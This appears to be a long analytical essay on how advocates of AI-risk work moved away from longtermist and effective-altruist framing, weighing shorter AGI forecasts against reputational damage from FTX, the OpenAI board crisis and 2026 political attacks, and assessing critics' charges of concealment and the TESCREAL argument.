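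By early 2026, Cotra was worried that her forecasts had been too cautious. In January she had predicted that by the end of the year the best AI agents would manage about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In February her employer, the testing organisation METR, estimated that a new model could already succeed at the same rate on tasks of about 12 hours (with a range of 5 to 66). In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all of AI research in 2026, including coming up with the ideas, and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

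Two other forecasts from 2026 also gave short timelines. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo brought one of his dates forward by more than a year after only three months. Alexander (2026) gave his own dates in *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecast | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 2040 |
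| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | mid-2028 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI clever enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

The dates in the last column are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series. But in 2022 Alexander was quoting a date thirty years away, and by 2026 his own estimate was eight years away.

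The change was uneven. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that many experts expected AGI later at the end of 2025 than they had a year before. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called AI agents "slop" that October and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying the newest ones, he said he had never felt so far behind in his own profession. Wiblin points out that AI had been improving at least as fast as ever during the months of pessimism, and that moods about AI since 2021 have changed somewhat independently of the technology.

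The months when AGI seemed less near are a small test of whether advocates' arguments follow the forecasts. If advocates had left out future generations only because AGI seemed near, some of them might have brought the subject back in those months. Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban both came out that autumn, and neither relied on future generations. This is weak evidence, though, because even the experts who expected AGI later mostly expected it within the lifetimes of people who could read the book.

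### ChatGPT and the extinction statement

Before ChatGPT, an advocate arguing from AGI alone had to ask the public to trust a forecast. Afterwards, anybody could type a question and see how well a machine answered it. This made the first step of the argument much easier to believe, though it didn't show that AI was dangerous.

Zabel's memo offers slight evidence that this affected who joined. It said that few people had come because of existential risk alone, but when she published it in June 2023, she added in brackets that this had seemed truer in 2022. People who came for that reason had mostly never called themselves effective altruists, so they can't have been trying to distance themselves from the name.

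On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention future generations or claim that AI mattered more than other causes.

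The wording is poor evidence for either explanation. Anyone seeking hundreds of signatures from people with different philosophies will choose a claim they all accept, whatever the state of AI or people's opinion of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center, so some of the movement's money supported an appeal that didn't use the movement's vocabulary.

The signatures are better evidence, and they support the explanation that AGI seemed near. Hinton had no effective-altruist past to hide. At the start of that month, he had announced that he was leaving Google and explained that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio had told Brundage in 2015 that AI might hit a wall of complexity.

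### 80,000 Hours narrows its work

The clearest case of an organisation changing course because of a forecast is the careers-advice group that helped to found effective altruism. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons:

- AGI by 2030 is plausible, which is much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier.
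- There is a limited time to influence AGI before countries settle on laws and norms for it.
- The organisation is in a good position to help more people use that time.

The staff had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but they now planned to do much less work on anything else. They would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, publish hardly any new articles on other subjects, and spend less effort on building the effective altruism community. They kept the old articles online and still listed other jobs on their job board, but with a higher bar for including them. They said that their values hadn't changed at all, and that they were making a bet that might fail.

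The stated reasons support the last remark, which might otherwise be read as politeness. Someone who compares causes and concludes that the largest problem will arrive within five years should move effort towards it. None of the reasons concerns reputation, and giving up other causes made the organisation harder to defend to people who think effective altruists care only about AI.

The wording of the announcement hints at some attention to appearances. In the version 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on the EA Forum, one heading was "Are EA values still important?" and the staff wrote that they still used "EA values" to set priorities. In the matching section on the organisation's own website, the staff ask whether the shift represents a change in values, and describe "core values" deeply informed by the principles of effective altruism. The substance is the same, and the difference in wording could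 mean that the staff thought the abbreviation would put the public off, or only that readers outside the movement wouldn't know it.

One critic on the forum objected that AGI arriving earlier doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. The critic, who worked on AI full-time, saw evidence that AGI might come sooner but also that the takeoff might be slower, and couldn't tell whether the case for AI as an existential risk had become stronger or weaker. The critic had also noticed 80,000 Hours recently giving more prominence to factory farming and great-power war, and took this as part of a wider retreat from the longtermism of the FTX years. If so, the organisation first broadened its list of causes because of the FTX scandal, then narrowed it in response to the AGI forecasts.

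### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026), he was an early investor in Anthropic, and MacAskill reportedly put him in touch with Elon Musk. In early 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund to support projects that would improve "humanity's long-term prospects". After FTX collapsed, a jury convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

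The movement had grown steadily until the collapse, which badly damaged it, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times. Longtermism was especially exposed because MacAskill had published *What We Owe the Future* less than three months before and had advised the Future Fund, which had taken its purpose almost word for word from longtermism.

Until that November, the movement's name seems to have helped AI-risk advocates more than it hurt them. In his 2022 reply under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill reported that most press coverage of his book was positive, although some people objected to the movement's ties with billionaires. By contrast, he wrote, many people hated AI risk because they saw it as an obsession of technology executives or as a doomsday cult. Zabel noted in her memo that effective altruism's work for the global poor had made existential risk seem less weird,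 though she thought this advantage had mostly or entirely disappeared.

Association with effective altruism probably did become more damaging suddenly. But FTX could also have affected the argument for reasons other than reputation. Longtermists had less money to promote their ideas after the FTX Future Fund, which had paid for longtermist projects, closed. Some effective altruists may also have become less confident in their moral reasoning after one of its most enthusiastic supporters stole billions of dollars.

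### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back.

The board did not mention AI risk in its announcement. But two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective-altruist organisations. Scribner (2026) also notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy had reportedly given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had nearly wrecked the industry's leading company. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, blamed the directors' effective altruism in an article the same month.

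FTX had made effective altruism look bad to the public. The OpenAI crisis probably did more damage inside the AI industry, where many safety researchers worked or wanted to work. Even researchers there who thought Altman should have gone now had a professional reason not to call themselves effective altruists.

### Teams and funds change their names

Ten days after Altman's dismissal, Barnes (2023) wrote in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that over the previous six months he had noticed organisations moving away from longtermism as the justification for their work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and speaking instead of "global catastrophic risks". He listed several name changes, and people from two of the organisations replied.

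| Whose | Old name | New name | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's recruiting team | EA Community Growth (Longtermism) | GCR Capacity Building | People doing this work were often trying to interest others in catastrophic risks or AI anyway |
| Giving What We Can's cause area | Creating a better future | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Donors can support the work for different moral reasons |
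| A fund run with Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | None for the name itself |

("GCR" is short for global catastrophic risk.) Giving What We Can also called its new fund for this area "Risk and Resilience".

Barnes guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of this. He thought the new names might well attract more money and people, but he was uneasy about them, partly because the term "global catastrophe" includes disasters from which humanity would recover. He also found it disorienting that a community which had promoted longtermism so loudly around MacAskill's book had more or less disowned the word a year later, and that hardly anybody admitted this or explained why.

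Zabel replied that her reasons were mostly not about public relations, and pointed out that she had drafted her memo while FTX was still rich and admired. She added that she had since come to expect AI sooner, which made her prefer the new term much more.

Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, also denied that public relations had motivated the change to its cause area. He said he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it. His organisation wanted a category broad enough for donors who hope to protect future generations and those who want to help people alive today. The category would still include recommendations that make sense only to longtermists. He said Giving What We Can had stopped handling communications for the Longtermism Fund so that it could judge Longview's grants more independently.

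People rarely admit to changing a name for the sake of appearances, so the denials alone are weak evidence. Zabel's denial is more credible because she had given the same reasoning before the scandal. Townsend also cited her memo as one of the arguments that had persuaded his organisation, but he was recalling this more than a year after FTX collapsed, and he gave no earlier document of his own.

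Two other replies complicate Barnes's guess. Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher, said she wasn't a longtermist and expected more people like her to join the field. For her, a name that didn't mention longtermism described the people doing the work more accurately. Stephen Clare pointed out that an organisation could avoid the word "longtermism" and still talk about caring for future generations, which has warm associations for most people. If an embarrassing word had been the only problem, that would have been an obvious replacement that kept the ethics, but the new names left the ethics out.

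### Anthropic keeps its distance

Anthropic's leaders have good reason to be careful with the effective-altruist label, because the company has unusually close links to the movement. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who now also works there and was once her brother Dario's roommate. *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders.

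Dario Amodei has said in several interviews that he isn't part of the effective altruism movement. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes two similar statements from a 2025 *Wired* article. Daniela Amodei said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher and one of Anthropic's first employees, said it was "not a theme of the organization".

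These statements may be sincere. Many people give to effective charities or worry about AI without joining a movement, and Scribner reports that neither of the Amodeis has ever identified as an effective altruist. But AFP says that Dario Amodei is considered a key figure in the early days of effective altruism and "now distances himself" from it.

Whichever is right, a forecast can't explain the denials, because someone who thinks AGI will arrive soon has no need to say whether they are an effective altruist. A company that needs customers, investors and government contracts has reason to avoid a controversial label, particularly when it is preparing to go public, as Anthropic was in 2026.

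### The attacks of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and the calls for a slowdown that followed, made effective altruism a national political issue. DataRepublican gives a critic's account of how this happened in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* (2026). Right-wing commentators on X suspected that Coxon's post was part of an organised campaign. They began to trace who funded the groups that supported a slowdown, and kept finding the label "effective altruism".

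Officials took it up within a week. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of President Trump saluting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the movement "defective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary in his department, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism.

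Later that month, a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei as one of the network's builders. The adviser also wrote that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and perhaps machine minds over Americans.

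Alexander had warned about almost exactly this attack in 2022. But Coxon and the others who asked for a slowdown said little about hypothetical people. Opponents brought up the philosophy even though it had been left out of the argument. They had found the connection by following grants, which can still be traced after a team changes its name.

The administration's main stated reason was competition with China. Its officials argued that the safety measures effective altruists want would slow American companies and let China win. Trump also rejected the danger, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over".

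Reporters saw other motives. Nolan and Forlini write that the administration feared a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had pushed up, and that attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit public worry about AI before it led to laws. The movement is an easy target because about 70% of its members lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an *Economist* leader that Hindustan Times ran in October, adds that the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic because the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. The writer thought critics who want faster AI development found it easier to attack the people than to answer their argument. An official told Curi and Caputo that the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little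 too weird".

People in both parties dislike the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told the same reporters that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

Effective altruism's leaders kept the name. In Khaleej Times, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them better. He cited attendance at the movement's October conference in New York as a sign that it was recovering. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if that meant its story sometimes went untold.

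The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, at first took the Defense Department's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), Singer asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could be against effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion that donors have sent to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. He conceded that some effective altruists consider the loss of all future generations a catastrophe that outweighs any short-term concern, and he attributed the administration's anger to this side of the movement.

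Robinson and Singer both answered an attack on the movement's reputation by talking about global health.

### What the dates rule out

This table sets the main changes in how people presented AI risk against the two events of November 2022.

| Date | Change | After FTX's collapse and ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Nanda's post | No |
| April 2022 | Alexander's post | No |
| July 2022 | Zabel writes her memo | No |
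| October 2022 | Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who donate, announces a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | No |
| May 2023 | The extinction statement | Yes |
| About May to November 2023 | The changes of name | Yes |
| March 2025 | 80,000 Hours focuses on AGI | Yes |
| 2025 | Daniela Amodei's and Askell's remarks in *Wired* | Yes |

*Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (Nanda, 2022) argued for leaving out the ethics on 11 February 2022, nine months before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released, so neither event can have started that argument. The OpenAI board crisis came too late to cause the name changes that Barnes listed, and the attacks of September 2026 came too late to cause anything else in the table.

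The argument was also quite popular before November 2022. Later EA Forum posts that link to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* include "My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk" from July and "Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement" from August. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued that year that people don't have to care about the distant future to support what longtermists want to do.

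Expectations about AI were part of the reason for the change. Alexander quoted Cotra's forecast, and Nanda said that Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series, which also drew on Cotra's work, had partly inspired him. But forecasts can't be the whole reason. Garfinkel remembered that around 2017 many longtermists had expected AGI soon and suddenly, yet in those years the movement's philosophers were making its ethics more ambitious. Advocates who expect AGI soon can leave out the ethics only if their audience might believe the forecast too, and in 2017 few outsiders would have.

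Another reason may be the growing publicity for longtermism, which Alexander objected to while it was under way. He opened by observing that the word "long-termism" was taking up more and more of effective altruism's branding, and gave as examples the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book. For most of the previous decade, hardly anyone outside the movement had heard of longtermism, so there was less reason to argue about whether to lead with it. Bankman-Fried's spending may therefore have helped to provoke the argument.

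Concern about how the ethics sounds was also there from the start. Alexander wrote about "practical and branding situations" and wanted to forestall attacks. Worrying about whether an argument persuades people is different from worrying that a name has become disreputable, though calling both "PR" can obscure the difference.

Dates are much less help in telling the two explanations apart after November 2022, because nearly everything later followed both events. The behaviour each explanation predicts is a more useful guide. If AGI seemed near, we would expect advocates and organisations to have moved effort from other causes to AI. If the name "effective altruism" had become a burden, we would expect them to have dropped words associated with it, whatever cause they worked on, and perhaps to have talked more about malaria.

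80,000 Hours moved effort to AI but still said it held effective-altruist values, as one would expect if short AGI forecasts caused the change in emphasis. Anthropic's leaders rejected the effective-altruist label while their company kept building AI and warning about it, which fits a worry about the name much better. The name changes in 2023 are mixed evidence. The funds involved also pay for work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and a short AGI forecast is no obvious reason to remove "longtermism" from the name of a fund that works on pandemics. But Covid had made pandemics seem like a danger to people now alive, which was one of Zabel's reasons in 2022.

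The two causes probably strengthened each other. In 2015, an advocate who dropped the wider ethical case would have struggled to explain why anyone should care about AI. By 2023, advocates could point to ChatGPT and Hinton's signature, so they lost very little by dropping effective altruism's damaged name.

### Records that would separate the two causes

The most useful records would be dated drafts from the organisations that changed their names. If Open Philanthropy's staff proposed a new name for Zabel's team between July and early November 2022, neither FTX's collapse nor ChatGPT could have been the reason. If the first proposal came in the weeks after the bankruptcy and mentioned donors or journalists, Barnes's guess would be much more plausible. Minutes and emails would also show whether anyone tested the new names on the public, as an organisation that cared mainly about appearances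 might have been expected to do. In the discussion under Barnes's post, David Moss of Rethink Priorities said he knew of no research directly comparing the approaches, and that it was very uncertain whether the new one was better for public relations.

Archived copies of websites could show when each organisation stopped using "longtermism" and "effective altruism", and whether it dropped both words at once. Since FTX damaged both names, an organisation worried about its reputation should have dropped both, while one that found longtermism unnecessary for its argument could have kept mentioning effective altruism. Interviews and talks from before November 2022 would help show whether the position of Anthropic's founders changed. If they were already declining the effective-altruist label when it was fashionable in Silicon Valley, their later denials don't indicate a change.

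An even better test would compare groups that only one of the causes could have affected. Malaria and animal charities with roots in effective altruism had reason to avoid the name after FTX, but short AGI forecasts gave them no reason to. The forecasts could have influenced AI safety groups with no ties to the movement, but those groups had no effective-altruist label to drop. If the charities dropped the name as fast as the AI groups with effective-altruist roots did, reputation was probably the main cause. If AI groups without those roots also started to talk less about future generations and more about the next ten years, the forecasts probably mattered more.

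## Critics who say the underlying priorities never changed

Some critics think that little changed except the presentation, and that many of the same people have had the same aims since before effective altruism had a name. If they are right, there was little change in priorities for shorter forecasts and a damaged reputation to explain.

They make three charges, which are easy to confuse:

| Charge | What it says | What would count against it |
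|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Effective altruism's leaders cared most about AI from the start, and used poverty to attract recruits | Leaders who said so openly, or who really did put poverty first |
| Continuity of ideas | Arguments about AGI carry on an older family of beliefs about improving or replacing humanity | People who reach the same conclusions without those beliefs |
| Wrong focus | AGI and the far future draw attention away from harm that AI does now | Signs that concern about one doesn't reduce concern about the other |

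Evidence for one charge often doesn't support the others, because a movement could be completely open about its aims and still have the wrong ones, and an idea with an ugly history can be correct.

### Two meanings for the same words

Gleiberman (2023) makes the most detailed case for concealment in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*. As a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, she watched the movement online for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter were from three forums: the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum that closed in 2014. The rest included blogs, tax forms, recordings of meetings and web pages that organisations had since deleted. She also traced grants between groups. She chose not to interview members, because the movement coaches them on talking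 to outsiders and she expected the forums to be more candid.

She concluded that the movement had two messages from the start, one about poverty for the public and one about AI and existential risk for committed members. Both used the same words, which she says made it easy to lead people from one to the other.

| Phrase | What the public understood | What core members meant |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
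| Cause-neutrality | Pay for bednets, not the local animal shelter | Work on AI safety, not bednets |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Estimates of expected value |
| The most effective charities | Those that GiveWell recommends | Groups that work on AI and existential risk |

Gleiberman calls such phrases "glittering generalities", a term used in a 1939 study of propaganda to describe words that audiences approve of without asking what the speaker means. If someone complained that AI safety wasn't what they had signed up for, a leader could answer that the movement had only ever promised to do good.

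The table alone doesn't show that anyone was deceptive, because a sincerely cause-neutral person could start with bednets and end up working on AI. To show a deliberate strategy, Gleiberman needs documents in which people say what they are doing, and she found some.

In a 2011 discussion on Felicifia, a high-school student noted that the careers project that became 80,000 Hours always talked about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, posting as "Utilitymonster", replied that this was exactly right, and that the project should "talk about lives saved with their public face", let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and direct resources there later if an excellent opportunity arose.

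The following year MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists tended to start out concerned about poverty or animals, then heard the arguments about existential risk, took them seriously and were often convinced. In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Yudkowsky thought that only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group, said in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

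MacAskill's remark is the most quotable of these but not the most damaging. It describes people changing their minds after hearing an argument, which is how persuasion normally works. It fits awkwardly, though, with *What We Owe the Future*, in which he said he had tried to write the case for longtermism that would have convinced him a decade earlier. A decade earlier he was already writing approvingly about people who had accepted the case for reducing existential risk. (The two claims are not quite the same, since a person can want to prevent extinction without being a longtermist.)

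Utilitymonster's advice is stronger evidence, because it is to tell different people different things. In 2015 Alexander wanted effective altruists to say less about AI in public, but by 2022 he wanted them to start with it. He believed in the danger both times but had changed his mind about what to tell newcomers, much as Gleiberman's account would predict.

### The funnel

The Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, a model it borrowed from marketing. The audience at the wide end has only heard of effective altruism. The levels below are followers, participants (many of whom have pledged to donate), contributors who help the movement grow, and a small core who devote their careers to it. People who lose interest on the way down count as "leakage".

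Gleiberman argues that people's causes changed as they became more committed to effective altruism, a process she regards as indoctrination. A newcomer might donate to a malaria charity. Someone more involved might become vegan or begin to worry about pandemics, and someone in the core would work full-time on AI safety or on recruiting others. Each step seemed reasonable given the one before, but a person who began by agreeing that it is good to help others could end up earning money to pay for AI researchers' personal assistants, so that humanity would one day colonise the galaxy.

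In her history of the funnel, leading organisations tried to reach as many people as possible from about 2013 to 2016, through newspaper columns, talks and MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. They then worried that mass media was spreading a simplified version of their ideas, and turned to personal conversations with people who already seemed likely to agree. By 2021 they were running short of moderately committed members and wanted to reach a wider audience again.

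Some recruits felt tricked. One anonymous former employee of an effective-altruist organisation complained in 2017 of hearing people say, with a wink, that poverty was just how they got people in the door. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that core members cared most about the far future, but the gap between what they believed and what they told the public reminded him of "a conspiracy or a church". Another member, Jeremy, came for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism, but said he had never felt duped.

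These testimonies show that both experiences happened, but not how common either was. Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, and to posts about how to communicate effective altruism. That is a sensible way to study what strategists were thinking, but it favors texts that discuss strategy. She doesn't report what share of her 4,836 texts support her conclusion, so the size of the collection is little evidence of how widespread the practice was.

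### Following the money

The amount the movement spent on fighting poverty makes it less likely that this work was mainly a way to attract people to AI. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, report that GiveWell directed more than $140 million to charities in 2018. Open Philanthropy gave over $270 million to AI safety research from 2016 to 2023, or about $34 million a year.

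In 2017, Open Philanthropy spent nearly three times as much on global health and development as on AI. Its figures can't simply be added to GiveWell's, because some of GiveWell's money came from the billionaire couple who fund Open Philanthropy. Other donors, including Jaan Tallinn and, for a few months, FTX, also paid for AI work, so the total for AI was more than $270 million.

Gleiberman also tracked funding, but she cites individual grants and purchases rather than totals by cause. The most striking example is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that the Centre for Effective Altruism bought for almost £15 million for retreats and conferences. Open Philanthropy paid about $23 million for the house and its renovation. This supports her complaint that a movement known for frugality had begun to spend lavishly on its own members, but $23 million is only about a sixth of what GiveWell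 directed to charities in 2018.

Still, spending is an imperfect measure of what leaders cared about. A funder who thought AI was the bigger problem might still have spent more on bednets in 2017, because there were few AI safety researchers to pay, while a malaria charity could use tens of millions of dollars almost at once. And some influential people valued the poverty work largely for its effect on the movement's image. Oliver Habryka, who helped decide which projects got longtermist funding, wrote in 2021 that he did not want the movement to focus entirely on longtermism, mainly because this would break "implicit promises" to the outside world.

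The surveys ask about members' views more directly. They show a movement that changed its mind slowly:

| When | Measure | Poverty and global health | AI or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Utilitymonster's guess at the share of Giving What We Can's members who were heavily interested in existential risk | | 10–15% |
| 2017 | Named as a top cause in the movement's survey | 41% | 16% (AI) |
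| 2024 | Position in the movement's survey | Joint top | Joint top (AI) |

The rows measure different things in different groups, so they don't give a rate of change. But if most members had shared the core's interest in AI from the beginning, AI would not have been so far behind poverty in 2017. Utilitymonster's own estimate implies that at least 85% of members had other concerns.

The 2017 survey report described the funnel in its results, saying that newcomers usually began with poverty and that AI seemed more appealing "with time and further exposure". Some of this could be selection. Gleiberman notes that many people who resisted the emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away after 2018. If members who prioritise poverty leave and those who prioritise AI stay, experienced members will favour AI even if nobody has changed their mind.

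Gleiberman responds to the surveys by arguing that ordinary members don't define effective altruism. She calls people who joined for the poverty work "grassroots effective altruists" and says the movement is essentially what its founders and the leaders of its main organisations say it is. Her thesis is therefore hard to refute with a survey, but it is also a claim about a few dozen influential people, which is much narrower than saying that effective altruism was always about AI.

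Even those people didn't all agree. Toby Ord was working at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped to make its first logo. But Holden Karnofsky, whose GiveWell was the other organisation from which the movement grew, publicly declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012 and took several more years to make AI a priority. (He had told GiveWell's board in January 2013 that he'd never thought proven interventions were the only way to do the most good, so he was open to speculative causes before he was persuaded of this one.)

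Interviews by Taillandier and colleagues suggest that effective altruists disagreed about the movement's priorities. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described a disconnect between leaders who had shifted towards existential risk and the rest of the community. A fellow at Bostrom's institute hoped that longtermism was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the movement's priorities changed through struggles between people with conflicting expectations, rather than through a simple shift from bednets to AI.

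### What the public could have known

Gleiberman quotes only public statements, which she read without creating a forum account. She describes the movement's interest in AI as "hidden in plain sight" and doesn't doubt that its members sincerely believe they are doing good.

The charge of concealment fails if it means keeping a secret, but people can also mislead by choosing what to emphasise. A student who had read *Doing Good Better* had no reason to look through old threads on Felicifia. Peter Singer's popular 2015 book ended with a chapter on existential risk and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he presented the subject as the outer reaches of philosophical conversation and told readers not to worry if it led in strange directions. A reader could finish the book without learning how seriously the movement's leaders took the subject.

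How much this matters depends on what people were asked to do. Donors to a malaria charity got the bednets they paid for, whatever Utilitymonster hoped they would do later. A student who joined a career programme expecting to work on poverty, then found that everyone senior to them thought that was a mistake, has more reason to complain. The movement eventually recognised the problem, and one of its guides for local groups warned that mentioning only the less controversial causes could feel like a "bait and switch".

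In 2017, Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, complained that people who donated only to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were writing introductory articles full of poverty examples. Brennan wanted everyone to name the cause they actually thought best.

The charge of concealment also became less plausible over time. By 2016, AI was on 80,000 Hours' public list of the world's most pressing problems, and Open Philanthropy had announced that AI safety was a priority. The charge is strongest for roughly 2011 to 2016, so it can't explain much about the 2020s, when advocates were choosing between two openly stated reasons to work on AI.

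Gleiberman thinks the 2022 debate over whether to say "longtermism" or "existential risk" was a distraction, because both terms promote the same activities. She argues that the aim was always to find the message that best produced what the movement's leaders and funders wanted, rather than to follow a philosophy wherever it led. MacAskill's reply to Alexander gives her argument some support, since he recommended trying out several messages to see which ones caught on.

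Nanda and Alexander would probably accept part of this criticism. They said openly that they were discussing how to introduce people to the subject, and Alexander thought the two approaches rarely differed in practice. But the philosophy mattered to some people. One computer science student told Taillandier and colleagues that he had at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but that he decided to work on it after thinking about population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may never exist. Bostrom's work on timing also shows that whether people count future generations can affect how long they think superintelligence should be delayed.

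### An older family of ideologies

A month after FTX collapsed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems. Gebru is known for her work on discrimination by AI, and Google had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She developed the argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The less familiar names refer to hopes of settling space, creating new kinds of minds and building a superhuman intelligence.

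In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations want to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their answer, that the values behind this goal come largely from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In Gebru and Torres's account, a second wave hoped to do it with technology, and kept the older idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which people can be ranked. Superintelligence, they argue, is the most extreme version of this improvement. Believers think it could bring utopia or extinction, and they treat the risk of extinction as a reason to build it before somebody less careful does.

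If this is right, an advocate who drops longtermism and talks only about AGI has removed one of the seven names and kept the rest of the worldview. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, applies the argument to Anthropic, calling it "basically an EA organization" whatever its founders say, and predicts that its stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. (The essay is a polemic that also calls effective altruism a cult.)

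Effective altruism has documented personal connections to transhumanism. Bostrom and Yudkowsky met as transhumanists. Gleiberman found that Pablo Stafforini, who later worked as MacAskill's research assistant, had founded the Argentine branch of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association in 2003. A researcher at Bostrom's institute told Taillandier and colleagues that effective altruism was "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense".

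In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts that these ideas have something in common but denies that they form one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. They can argue about this because both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely decide the future. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats have different programmes even though they share assumptions about voting and free speech that a medieval peasant would notice. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy.

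Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry most about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever they think about future people. Nearly everyone who works on the problem thinks an AI disaster is likely enough to threaten people now alive, and few people, if any, have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of one.

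This is a good answer to the claim that advocates must secretly rely on longtermism. Samuel Butler and Alan Turing also expected machines to take control, long before anyone combined these seven ideas. And whether a superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on who first worried about it or why, so the history of the belief can't show that it is false.

The argument about ideology is more useful for explaining why people want to build AGI. A belief that superintelligence would bring utopia gives companies a reason to keep going despite the danger, and Yudkowsky held such a belief in 2001. But profit and competition with China are also reasons, and neither requires transhumanist beliefs.

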